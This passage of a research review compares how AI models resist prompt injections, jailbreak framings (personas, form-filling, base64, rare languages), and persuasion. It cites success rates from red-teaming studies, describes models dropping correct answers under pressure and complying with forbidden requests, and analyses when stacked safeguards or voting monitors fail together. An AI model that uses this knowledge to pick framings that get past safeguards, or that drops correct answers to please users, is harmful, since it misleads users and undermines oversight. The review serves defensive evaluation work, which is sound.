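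The Arena's organisers compared two versions of Kimi K2 on the same 2,449 attacks. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time on the version that reasons before answering and 35% on the version that doesn't. With this many attacks, sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the five-point gap. The collection included attacks that participants had found on the reasoning version but none they had found on the other, which put the reasoning version at somewhat of a disadvantage, so the true benefit of reasoning may be larger. However, differences in how Moonshot trained the two versions could account for some of the gap.

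Even so, the effect is small compared with the differences between developers in the same test, where Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 2.5% with reasoning switched off. It is also unclear which attacks benefit from reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues note that fake chain of thought, for example, may work differently on models that produce their own reasoning.

### The same model in different software

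An agent consists of a model and a program that gives it tools, passes it information and carries out its commands. INFUSE used Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program in which the model issues one command at a time. To see how much the program matters, Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded there and replayed them in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents with a more structured set of tools. They kept the model, task and attack the same, and only 102 of the 456 replays (22.4%) succeeded.

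The last column of the table shows the original success rate multiplied by the share of replays that worked. This is an estimate of the share of all attempted attacks that would work in both programs.

| Program | Model | Success in Mini-SWE-Agent | Replays | Replays that worked | Estimated success in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% | 19% |
| Claude Code | GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% | 9% |
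| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% | 3% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% | 10% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% | 2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5-Nano | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% | 1% |

The change of software probably explains only part of the drop. All the replayed attacks had worked once, but some would have failed on a second try even in Mini-SWE-Agent, and the main results don't include such a rerun. If half the attacks would have worked again, as happened with some models in the Arena, the change of software would account for a fall from about 50% to 22%, rather than from 100%. Some attacks may also have failed because GPT-4o-mini could not carry them out with the new tools. It completed only 14% to 21% of its users' tasks in the two commercial programs, compared with 63% under attack in the main benchmark.

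The result also doesn't mean that Claude Code and Codex CLI are safer overall, because Nguyen and colleagues replayed only attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent. Attacks that failed there might work in the commercial programs. The researchers caution that the ranking of models may not carry over from one program to another, because the models with the highest original rates did not always have the highest replay rates. In the table's last column, though, the order within each program is the same as in Mini-SWE-Agent. The replays show that software changes which attacks work, but they give little reason to think that the software reverses the ranking of these models.

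Small changes to the software can also have large effects. For five models, the researchers chose 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, so that a defence would have something to prevent. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Adding explicit instructions to ignore injected commands cut the success rate to 14.3%, and labelling each piece of outside text with its source cut it to 25.7%. Two guard models, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, which their makers designed to catch harmful conversation rather than commands hidden in files, only reduced it to about 44%.

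The effect of a defence also depended on the model. Paraphrasing outside text before the model read it lowered the average attack success rate by 16.3 percentage points, but raised it by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The added instructions lowered the attack success rate by 68.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They also led Gemini to complete more of its users' tasks, while Gemma 3 12B completed fewer.

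## Does a model that resists one kind of attack resist the others?

Models that resist one style of jailbreak usually resist other styles too, but their jailbreak results are a poor predictor of how well they resist prompt injections. Even among jailbreaks, a change of wording can reverse which of two models is more resistant.

### What a single trait would look like

If robustness were one trait, models would rank in much the same order on jailbreaks, injections and every other kind of attack. Researchers usually check this with factor analysis. They give many models several tests, calculate how the scores correlate, and look for the smallest number of hidden variables, called factors, that could produce those correlations. If one factor explained most of the variation in scores, that would suggest robustness is a single trait.

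No published study appears to have done this for jailbreaks, injections and manipulation together on a large set of models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It analysed the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation but fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. But none of the benchmarks tests injections, and most consist of requests with no jailbreak added.

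One of the three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, covers three benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also refused more of the harmless ones, so some of what looks like general robustness is just a general readiness to refuse. Truthfulness, another factor, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

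The remaining factor links the benchmarks AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues label it contextual harm. But only these two of the eight benchmarks score answers by searching for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The researchers acknowledge that they can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

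Models with similar scores on all eight benchmarks could still fail on different requests. In 41 pairs of models, the two models' scores on every benchmark were too close to distinguish with a 40-question test. The models in these pairs typically got different verdicts on 1,052 of the 5,067 requests. Each model answered each request only once, so some of these differences are noise.

### Jailbreaks and injections on the same models

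Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on both kinds of attack. InjecAgent measures whether an agent follows instructions hidden in the output of its tools. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when the user openly asks for it. To test jailbreaks, the researchers combined 50 forbidden requests with three well-known templates. The table shows how similarly the tests ranked the models.

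| Tests compared | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks and jailbreaks | 19 | 0.72 (adjusted for capability) |
| Injections and jailbreaks | 21 | 0.21 (adjusted for capability) |
| Injections and harmful tasks | 19 | −0.33 |

Harmful tasks and jailbreaks both test whether a model helps a user do harm, and they ranked the models similarly. The injection test ranked them differently from both. With only 19 models, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.2 could easily have produced the observed correlation of −0.33. That range includes zero but excludes the strong positive correlation that a single trait behind all three results would produce.

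Differences in capability may have pushed the −0.33 down. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it can't do the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all the main tests, but it resisted only 32% of injections. GPT-4.1-nano resisted the most injections, 94%, and scored below average on AgentHarm. Llama's 32% is uncertain because it gave a usable answer to only 116 of the 300 injections. Depending on how the rest are counted, it resisted between 12% and 74%.

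A factor analysis of these results found no factor stronger than random data would produce. But 18 models are too few for such an analysis to find much, so this isn't strong evidence against a common trait.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI's report, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025), compared Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models, two that reason before answering (o3 and o4-mini) and two that don't (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1).

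The models ranked differently on different tests. One test used a kind of direct injection, conversations in which a user tries to talk the model out of its operator's instructions. The two Claude models did best on it, slightly ahead of o3. On jailbreaks, o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than both Claude models.

Neither gap is solid evidence. People had developed the conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, which gave Claude an advantage. On jailbreaks, OpenAI checked many of the apparent failures by hand and concluded that most of Claude's deficit came from the automatic grader's mistakes. In one case, a prejudiced landlord asked for a polite way to turn tenants away. Opus 4 replied with lawful screening criteria, and the grader counted the answer as a successful jailbreak.

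The models differed more clearly in which jailbreaks worked. The Claude models were most vulnerable to requests rephrased as questions about the past, such as how people used to do something harmful. OpenAI's o3 resisted these better and failed mostly on requests encoded in base64, a few translations into rare languages, and combinations of several tricks. The Claude models sometimes resisted requests in rare languages, apparently because they didn't understand them.

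Another test asked each model to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving away answers, while users tried to talk it into revealing them. Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off and o3 performed best, but they tended to fail on different prompts. Sonnet resisted appeals to outside authority or sympathy, such as a message from a programme director or a plea on behalf of a blind student, but was more likely to give in when the user claimed that the tutoring rules had changed. OpenAI's o3 showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI did not publish counts for this comparison, so it isn't clear how large the difference was.

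In the tutor test, some prompts also succeeded or failed against nearly every model. All seven versions resisted far-fetched claims, such as an award that lets the tutor break the rules for a day. Only one resisted a calm message from a supposed fellow tutor who wanted to evaluate its teaching.

### The same model in different settings

In the Arena, resistance to injection varied with the job an agent was doing. Dziemian and colleagues report that, across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents using ordinary software tools, 3.1% on agents operating a computer through screenshots, and 2.5% on coding agents. They suggest that the coding scenarios, which came from real coding sessions, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

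Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did not follow this order. Both were weaker in computer use than in tool use (16.2% and 8.9% for Gemini, 1.1% and 0.6% for Opus). The organisers name Opus as the only model for which tool use was not the weakest setting, but by their figures Gemini was another exception.

Gemini's gap is large and contributes heavily to its last place in the competition. The difference for Opus is much less certain, because participants broke it only about 60 times in total. The computer-use setting also had only eight scenarios, so a few easy ones could have raised its overall rate. The most effective attack strategies mostly differed between settings, which may have made some models look weaker where participants happened to find a good one.

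Most Arena attacks counted as successful only if the model both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the attack's conditions in about 53% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 8.5%.

The two failures don't always go together. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to break than Nova 1 Premier, but when an attack did get it to act, its reply met the conditions more often (37.8% of the time, compared with 33.2% for Nova 1 Premier). A user who checks the agent's replies would be somewhat less likely to notice a successful attack on Nova 2 Lite.

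### Rewording, images and personas

*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how models respond to different forms of the same harmful request. It tested 16 models that accept images. It combined each of 272 harmful requests with six framings, five kinds of image, and two forms of delivery (typed text or text inside a picture). Each model faced all 16,320 combinations, and the attack success rate ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V.

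For most models, the attack success rate depended far more on framing than on delivery, meaning whether the text was typed or pictured. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate varied by 90.8 percentage points between framings and by only 0.8 points between typed and pictured text. Only LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 was more sensitive to delivery, which changed its rate by 50.5 points, compared with 35.3 for framing. Delivery also changed the rates for Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by about 34 points each, though framing still mattered more. The comparison somewhat favours framing, because there were six framings and only two delivery methods, and the gap between the best and worst of six options tends to be larger than the gap between two.

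If resistance to jailbreaks were one trait, all the framings should rank the models alike. Four framings, which present the request as academic analysis, a story, computer code or a form to complete, produce similar rankings, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.88. The ranking from a fifth framing, which asks for harmful material on the pretext of safety, correlates less strongly with those four, at 0.58 to 0.67.

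The sixth framing tells the model to act as a particular system with its own rules, and its correlations with the other five are only 0.26 to 0.54. It worked on Qwen2.5-VL-7B less than 1% of the time and on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B 22% of the time. The order was reversed for the academic framing, which worked on Qwen2.5-VL-7B 91% of the time and on Qwen3-VL-8B 25% of the time. Each rate comes from 2,720 responses, so chance can't explain the reversal.

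A model that resists most framings of a harmful request can still be vulnerable to one. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 9% of the time overall, but 32% when the request was presented as a form to complete. None of the other five framings worked more than 10% of the time.

A model's resistance can also change when the attack stays the same. Operators often give a model a role or personality in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote jailbreaks for seven older open models with no persona, then sent the same jailbreaks to those models after assigning each of five personalities. The next table shows the success rate of one attack method, LAA, on three of the models.

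| Model | No persona | Conscientious | Extraverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 58% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 86% | 38% |

The extraverted persona made the LAA attack more successful on Llama 2 7B and much less successful on Llama 3.1 8B. The effect also depended on the attack. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious persona raised LAA's success by 56 points, but it raised PAIR's by only 4 points and had no effect on AutoDAN's. No persona was safe or dangerous in general, and without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request under every persona.

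Each rate comes from only 50 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but large effects like the 56-point jump are unlikely to be noise. The rates also depend on exact wording. When Park and colleagues rewrote each persona description for Llama 2 13B ten times, the five personalities kept the same order, but the average success rate for the agreeable one rose from 6% to 18%. Such large effects may be less common in current models, since the newest of the seven dates from 2024.

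Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. With no persona, LAA succeeded 14% of the time on Llama 2 13B. Giving the model the role of a philosophy tutor raised that rate by 50 percentage points, while the role of a performance engineer lowered it by 10. Attack success rates may therefore be quite different from a published jailbreak score once an operator adds a system prompt.

### Why training against one attack may not help against another

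Resisting jailbreaks and resisting injections require a model to detect different things. To refuse a jailbreak, it has to detect that the user is asking for something harmful. An injected instruction may ask for something harmless in itself, such as marking an email as read, and the model has to detect that the instruction came from the email rather than the user. Learning to refuse dangerous requests from users therefore doesn't teach a model to ignore commands in emails, or vice versa. Training a model to follow its user's instructions more closely could even protect it from injections while making it more likely to help a malicious user.

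The same mismatch probably explains why guard models built to detect harmful conversation stopped far fewer injections in the INFUSE tests than an explicit instruction to ignore injected commands did.

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: those that set up a misleading context, those that disguise the request, and optimised attacks that steer how the model begins its answer. A model that has learned to recognise a disguised request may still fail when an attacker steers its first words. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested open models and found that defences added at the time of use helped against simple attacks but less against long, complex jailbreaks.

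Training on plain harmful requests may not prepare a model for any kind of jailbreak. When *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) added jailbreaks to direct requests, the safety ranking changed substantially. Llama models had looked robust on direct requests, but their failure rates rose at least several-fold. Claude models remained robust and in some cases failed less often than before. These results fit Chang and colleagues' finding that safety examples mainly affect jailbreaks that resemble them.

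### How much resistance is general?

Good evidence points to a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) ran a factor analysis on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and found one factor about seven times as strong as the next. Models that refused requests involving one type of harm mostly refused the others. The paper infers that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. That may be right, but training models to refuse all these harms at once would produce the same pattern even if each model handled them separately.

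The general tendency also weakens when the requests are more varied. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) rejected a single-factor statistical model for HarmBench, which includes ordinary harmful requests, requests for copyrighted text, and requests that come with background material. Its preferred statistical model has a separate dimension for each of these three types of request.

It is less clear whether resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to injections are generally related. Wang, Han and colleagues found weak correlations, but their data come mostly from mid-range models that newer ones have since replaced. Among the stronger models of late 2025, those from Anthropic and OpenAI did well against both. Attacks on Claude and GPT models succeeded notably rarely in the Arena, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the two lowest attack success rates in MMJailBench. The next lowest rate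 in MMJailBench was 19.8%, more than twice Claude's.

That shared lead may not come from a single trait. Both companies have trained their models against jailbreaks and against injections, which could produce good results on both even if neither kind of training helped with the other. Which company's models do better also seems to depend on the attack. GPT-5 resisted MMJailBench's jailbreaks better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but the Claude family resisted injections better than the GPT models when the Arena's organisers reran their collection of successful attacks. Similarly, in the 2025 exchange between the two companies, OpenAI's reasoning models were slightly ahead on jailbreaks and Claude was slightly ahead on conflicting instructions.

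## Are some models easier to persuade in general, or only by certain tactics?

Some models are easier to persuade in general, giving in to almost every kind of persuasion, while others give in to almost none. But two models that give in equally often can give in to different requests, and a model that resists persuasion in one language or subject may not resist it in another. The evidence that each model is especially vulnerable to its own particular tactic is weaker than several studies suggest.

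### Three ways of giving in

A model may change its answer when a user says it is wrong. If the first answer was right, the model has given in to pressure. If it was wrong, the model may have been guessing, with no good reason to prefer its guess to the user's view. Researchers call both cases sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In a third case, a user persuades the model to do something that its developer or operator forbids.

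To keep a correct answer when a user disputes it, a model must know the answer and be willing to disagree. The less it knows, the more often it will defer out of ignorance. Whether it refuses a forbidden request depends on its safety training and on how clear the rule is, so a model can refuse dangerous requests and still give up a correct answer to a sum.

Claude 4.5 did very well in one persuasion study and badly in another. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 19 models played an emergency doctor while a simulated patient pressed for treatment that the doctor's guidelines advised against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in across 75 conversations. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) challenged nine models' correct answers to multiple-choice questions eight times in a row. Claude 4.5 dropped its correct answer at least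 once on 347 of 664 questions (52%), more than any other model, though it often returned to that answer later. The two studies may have used different versions of the model. Another plausible reason for the contrast is that the model had written guidelines to rely on when it played the doctor, but only its own answer to defend in the multiple-choice test.

### Five tactics in the emergency room

The simulated patients wanted opioids for back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a brain scan for a migraine-like headache. Another model played the patient for ten exchanges, using one of five tactics: appealing to fear, telling stories about other people, persistently challenging the doctor, treating the request as already settled, or citing supposed studies. Each doctor model faced every combination of patient and tactic five times.

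Persuasion succeeded from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But the five tactics had nearly equal success rates when averaged across models, from 35.1% to 39.3%. Peng and colleagues infer that a model vulnerable to one tactic is generally vulnerable to all of them.

A tactic's average success rate doesn't show whether it works on every model. If half the models gave in only to fear and the other half only to cited studies, both tactics would succeed 50% of the time. The paper's regression attributes about 64% of the remaining variation to which model played the doctor, but it can't detect a tactic that works on only one model because it assumes that each tactic changes the odds equally for every model.

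Peng and colleagues don't report results for each combination of model and tactic, but the totals are enough to answer the question for some models. Mistral Medium 3.1 always gave in, two models never did, and three gave in once each, so none of these six can be especially vulnerable to one tactic. GPT-5 gave in 13 times, all in the brain scan scenario, where it faced each tactic only five times, so at least three tactics must have worked. The totals aren't enough to answer the question for the other 12 models. For example, GPT-4o mini gave in 35 times out of 75. It could have given in to every tactic about half the time, or to two tactics every time and to the rest rarely.

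The published results show that vulnerability depends on the request. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same overall rate, giving in 35 times each, but GPT-5 mini agreed to opioids in 56% of conversations and Gemini in only 12%. For antibiotics the order was reversed, with GPT-5 mini at 32% and Gemini at 60%. Each percentage comes from 25 conversations, and the opioid gap is too large to attribute to chance.

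### Results for every model and tactic

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for forbidden requests by model and tactic, a breakdown that the emergency-room study lacks. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to rewrite 300 harmful requests with six persuasion tactics, translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and sent them to five open models. Success rates for the 30 pairings of model and tactic ranged from 31% to 82%.

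Ease of persuasion looks much more like a general trait of each model than a set of weaknesses to particular tactics. Nanda 10B, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, was the hardest to persuade with all six tactics. Appeals to what the listener supposedly already believes were the least successful tactic on all five models. Each model's average and each tactic's average together account for about 97% of the variation among the 30 persuasion rates. Nanda's low rates produce much of that figure, but it is still about 90% without Nanda.

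The rates pool four languages and ten kinds of harm, so a model could be more vulnerable in one language or to one kind of harmful request than its overall rate suggests. The rates also don't isolate the effect of persuasion. Persuasive wording raised success by 39 percentage points over plain requests on Qwen3 8B but by only 11 on Llama 3.1 8B, which often complied with the plain requests. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for opinions. Persuasion tactics produced more lasting changes of stance in GPT and Mistral agents, while a Llama agent changed its stance most often when the researchers used no tactic.

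### Attackers trained to persuade

In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the evidence that different tactics work on different models. They trained small attacker models to jailbreak four older open models in conversations of up to five turns, choosing from 40 persuasion tactics. For each target, they measured how often each tactic worked when used.

Logical argument worked 53% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, and storytelling worked 63% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B. Claims of evidence worked 34% of the time on Qwen but only 10% on Llama. Most of the successful attacks on Gemma 2 9B used storytelling. Appeals to commitments and relationships accounted for 7.8% of the successful attacks on Mistral 7B and at most 2.5% of those on any other model.

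Feng and colleagues call these patterns fingerprints, but storytelling and logical argument were the main successful tactics on all four models, and more than 90% of the successful attacks on Mistral used neither commitments nor relationships. The attackers also chose their own tactics, so a tactic may have a low success rate because they used it on harder requests. The researchers acknowledge this and say a proper test would assign tactics at random.

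They also use the fingerprints to explain transfer. Attackers trained on Gemma or Llama succeeded about 84% of the time on the other three models, compared with 57% for the attacker trained on Mistral. Part of this gap arises because the Mistral attacker's transfer test excluded Mistral, the easiest target. But the Mistral attacker also did worse on the same targets. Against Gemma, it succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 74% for the attacker trained on Llama.

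Feng and colleagues suggest that the other attackers had learned widely effective tactics, while the Mistral attacker had used some of its training to learn tactics that work only on Mistral. But those tactics produced so few of its successes that they probably explain only a small part of the gap. Mistral may have been too easy a target for the attacker to learn much, as happened with the injection attackers trained on weak models. Training an attacker on the target raised success by only 1 to 12 percentage points over the best attacker trained on another model, so most of what the attackers learned was useful against all four models.

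### Right answers and wrong answers

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) distinguishes models that give up a correct answer from models that never had one. Pokharel and Agrawal asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged every answer with four kinds of pressure, none of which named an alternative answer. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and on Global MMLU, which covers academic subjects.

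| Model | Flat contradiction | Most people disagree | Repeated doubt | Emotional plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56%, 69% | 41%, 60% | 39%, 50% | 60%, 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31%, 42% | 47%, 42% | 25%, 39% | 41%, 51% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39%, 48% | 17%, 14% | 13%, 14% | 16%, 18% |

Pokharel and Agrawal conclude that each model is most vulnerable to a different tactic. The evidence is good for GPT-5.4 mini, which gave in to flat contradiction more than twice as often as to any other tactic. It is weaker for the other two models, because the emotional plea worked best on both for academic questions, and the small difference between the plea and flat contradiction for Llama on TruthfulQA could be due to chance.

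Each kind of pressure also had only one wording, translated into the six languages, so a model might be vulnerable to that wording rather than to the tactic. Other studies give reason to suspect this. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) found emotional appeals the least effective tactic on a group of seven open models that included Llama 3.1 8B. Claims of expertise were the least effective tactic in Li and colleagues' quiz, but citing authorities was the most effective in the Indian-language tests. These studies use similar labels for quite different messages. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also describes earlier work in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured rate of sycophancy.

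The distinction between right and wrong answers matters more than the tactic. The next table averages the results over all four kinds of pressure, with one figure for each set of questions in the same order as before. The last column is calculated from the published shares of each outcome.

| Model | Changed a right answer | Changed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49%, 64% | 79%, 85% |
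| Qwen2.5 7B | 35%, 42% | 74%, 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21%, 23% | 64%, 69% |

All three models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, and they differed much less in how often they changed wrong answers than in how often they changed right ones. When they changed a wrong answer, they switched to the right one 40% to 45% of the time, compared with the third expected from choosing at random among the other three options. A benchmark that counts every change of answer as a failure therefore penalises models for correcting themselves. It also penalises less accurate models more, because they have more wrong answers to change.

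### Language and subject

Which model is easiest to persuade can depend on the language. In English, Qwen2.5 7B gave up 64% of its correct TruthfulQA answers, compared with 51% for Llama and 26% for GPT-5.4 mini. In Japanese, it gave up only 10%, compared with 47% for Llama and 23% for GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen knew more of the answers in English than in Japanese, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it was easier to persuade in English.

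For forbidden requests, a low success rate may only mean that the model writes poorly in the language of the request. Nanda complied with 68% of the persuasive requests in Hindi but 23% in Punjabi. When Mondal and colleagues told a model to answer in English to Punjabi requests about illegal activity, the success rate rose from 69% to 82%. The model had the harmful knowledge but was less able to express it in Punjabi.

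Which model is easier to persuade also depends on the subject. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) argued against six models' correct yes-or-no answers over four turns. Llama 3.3 70B kept its correct answer on 45% of general factual questions, and Mistral 7B did so on 9%. When the questions asked whether a message was hateful, Llama kept its correct answer on 7% and Mistral on 46%.

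In the same study, a single tactic made one model easier to persuade and another harder. On the factual questions, presenting the persuader as a supervisor lowered Llama 3.3 70B's resistance from 45% to 32% but raised Mistral 7B's from 9% to 27%.

### Reasoning models over eight rounds

Li and colleagues tested whether models that reason before answering defend their answers better. Eight of the nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. The exception, Claude 4.5, showed no significant improvement. GPT-5.1 dropped a correct answer at least once on only 33 of 578 questions (6%). But all nine models are also newer than GPT-4o, so other improvements in training could account for some of the difference.

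Pokharel and Agrawal tested the same models with and without reasoning. When they asked a model to reason briefly in English before its final answer, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 16 to 34 percentage points. Telling the model not to change its answer just because someone disagreed lowered that share by 13 to 26 points for Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini, but did little or nothing for Llama.

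The eight-round test also offers the clearest sign that models have specific weak points. Li and colleagues gave every model the same eight kinds of challenge in random order, then sorted the questions on which a model gave in by the kind of challenge that caused it.

| Pressure | Claude 4.5 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple doubt or disagreement | 109 | 8 |
| Expertise, consensus or false agreement | 121 | 29 |
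| Suggesting a particular wrong answer | 41 | 44 |
| Emotional appeal or rudeness | 76 | 11 |
| Total | 347 | 92 |

Grok gave way far less often than Claude overall, but it was as vulnerable to a suggested wrong answer. If the two models differed only in general persuadability, Grok should have resisted suggested answers better too. Li and colleagues' counts don't fully support their description of suggested answers as effective against every model. Suggestions made up one challenge in eight, so they would have caused about 5 of Grok-3's 39 failures if they worked as well as the other challenges, but they caused only 2.

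### Resisting false claims and accepting corrections

A model that never changed its answers would resist all manipulation, but it would also reject true corrections. Tan and colleagues tested nine models for both resistance to manipulation and openness to correction. When a model answered a question correctly, they argued for a wrong answer over three turns, and when it answered incorrectly, they argued for the right one.

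Across the nine models, those that gave up fewer correct answers also tended to accept fewer corrections. The two rates correlated at about 0.85 on knowledge questions and 0.59 on safety questions, where the model had to pick the safe answer. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only nine models.

GPT-4o was the hardest to mislead on safety questions but also the least likely to accept a correction. This is partly a selection effect, because GPT-4o got only 15% of the safety questions wrong, so the corrections covered only the unusual cases in which its answer differed from the answer key.

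The researchers then trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B only to resist false claims, and another to resist false claims and accept true corrections.

| Model | Misled on knowledge | Corrected on knowledge | Misled on safety | Corrected on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% | 12% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Llama, trained to resist | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama, trained on both | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

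After training only to resist persuasion, Llama gave up almost no correct safety answers, but it also accepted almost no corrections. On safety questions, the balanced training made Llama much harder to mislead, and it still accepted corrections about as often as before.

On knowledge questions, the balanced version was still misled 74% of the time, probably because a model that lacks a fact has little basis for distinguishing a true correction from a false one, whereas it can often identify the safer of two answers from the answers themselves. Better knowledge may be the only way to reduce that kind of deference without making the model reject true corrections too. The training and the test used the same persuasion techniques, so the gains might be smaller against a tactic that wasn't in the training.

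## Do several different models or safeguards protect better than one?

Several models or safeguards usually protect better than one if an attack has to get past all of them. The gain tends to be smaller than it would be if they failed independently, because they often fail on the same attacks. If an attacker needs to break only one of them, adding more makes the system easier to break.

### How often two models fail together

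Suppose a share p₁ of attacks breaks one model and a share p₂ breaks another. If the failures were unrelated, p₁p₂ of the attacks would break both. Rearranging the correlation formula from the first section gives the rate when the failures have a correlation of ρ:

share that breaks both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the failure rates are 10% and 5%, p₁p₂ is 0.5% and the square root is about 6.5%. With a correlation of 0.4, the share that breaks both is 0.5% + 0.4 × 6.5%, or about 3.1%. The table shows this case and four others.

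| How the failures relate | Correlation | Breaks both | Breaks at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same attack | −0.08 | 0% | 15% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Slightly related | 0.1 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Moderately related | 0.4 | 3.1% | 11.9% |
| Nested | 0.69 | 5% | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two models' failures more than doubles the joint failure rate compared with independent failures. The joint rate can't exceed 5%, the stronger model's failure rate, because any attack that breaks both models must break the stronger one.

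The formula is exact only when both models face the same attacks and each result is a yes or a no. Chang and colleagues' correlations of around 0.8 are between rates, so using them directly in this formula would overstate the joint failure rate. For rates, the square root becomes the product of two standard deviations, which measure how much each model's rate varies from prompt to prompt.

The formula also describes an average over a fixed list of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. An attacker who picked attacks at random from the list would need about 138 tries for a 50% chance of finding one that breaks both models if their failures were unrelated, but only about 22 if the correlation were 0.4.

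### One weak model or two

Whether diversity helps depends on how the system uses its models. Suppose one model drafts an answer and another must approve it before the user sees it. A harmful answer reaches the user only if both models fail, so the "breaks both" column applies and a low correlation helps.

Suppose a company runs two assistants with access to the same customer records. An attacker can steal the records by breaking either one, so the "breaks at least one" column applies. The risk is 14.5% if the failures are unrelated and 11.9% at a correlation of 0.4. Different weak points are a disadvantage here because more attacks will work on at least one of the assistants. But even if every attack that broke the stronger model also broke the weaker one, the risk would still be 10%, the weaker model's own failure rate. Replacing the weaker model would therefore usually reduce the risk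 more than making the two models more alike.

The same applies when a service lets its users choose between models. An attacker who knows only the overall success rates will pick the weaker model and succeed 10% of the time. One who also knows which attacks break each model can choose the model to suit the attack, which raises the success rate to between 10% and 15%.

The gap between the two designs is much wider for models as unequal as those in the Arena. If the competition's success rates held when both models faced the same attacks, an attacker would succeed at most 0.5% of the time if they had to break both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least 8.5% of the time if they could choose between them.

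### Majority voting

A majority vote falls between these two designs. Suppose three models judge whether an agent's next action is safe, and the action goes ahead if at least two approve. If each model wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority wrongly approves 2.8% of them. If the models always make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than a single model.

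Between those extremes, the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the majority is wrong. With a correlation of 0.4, both models in any pair are wrong together 4.6% of the time. If every action that fools two of the models also fools the third, the majority is wrong 4.6% of the time. If no action ever fools all three, the majority is wrong 13.8% of the time, which is worse than using one model. Anyone designing such a vote therefore has to measure how often all three models are wrong together.

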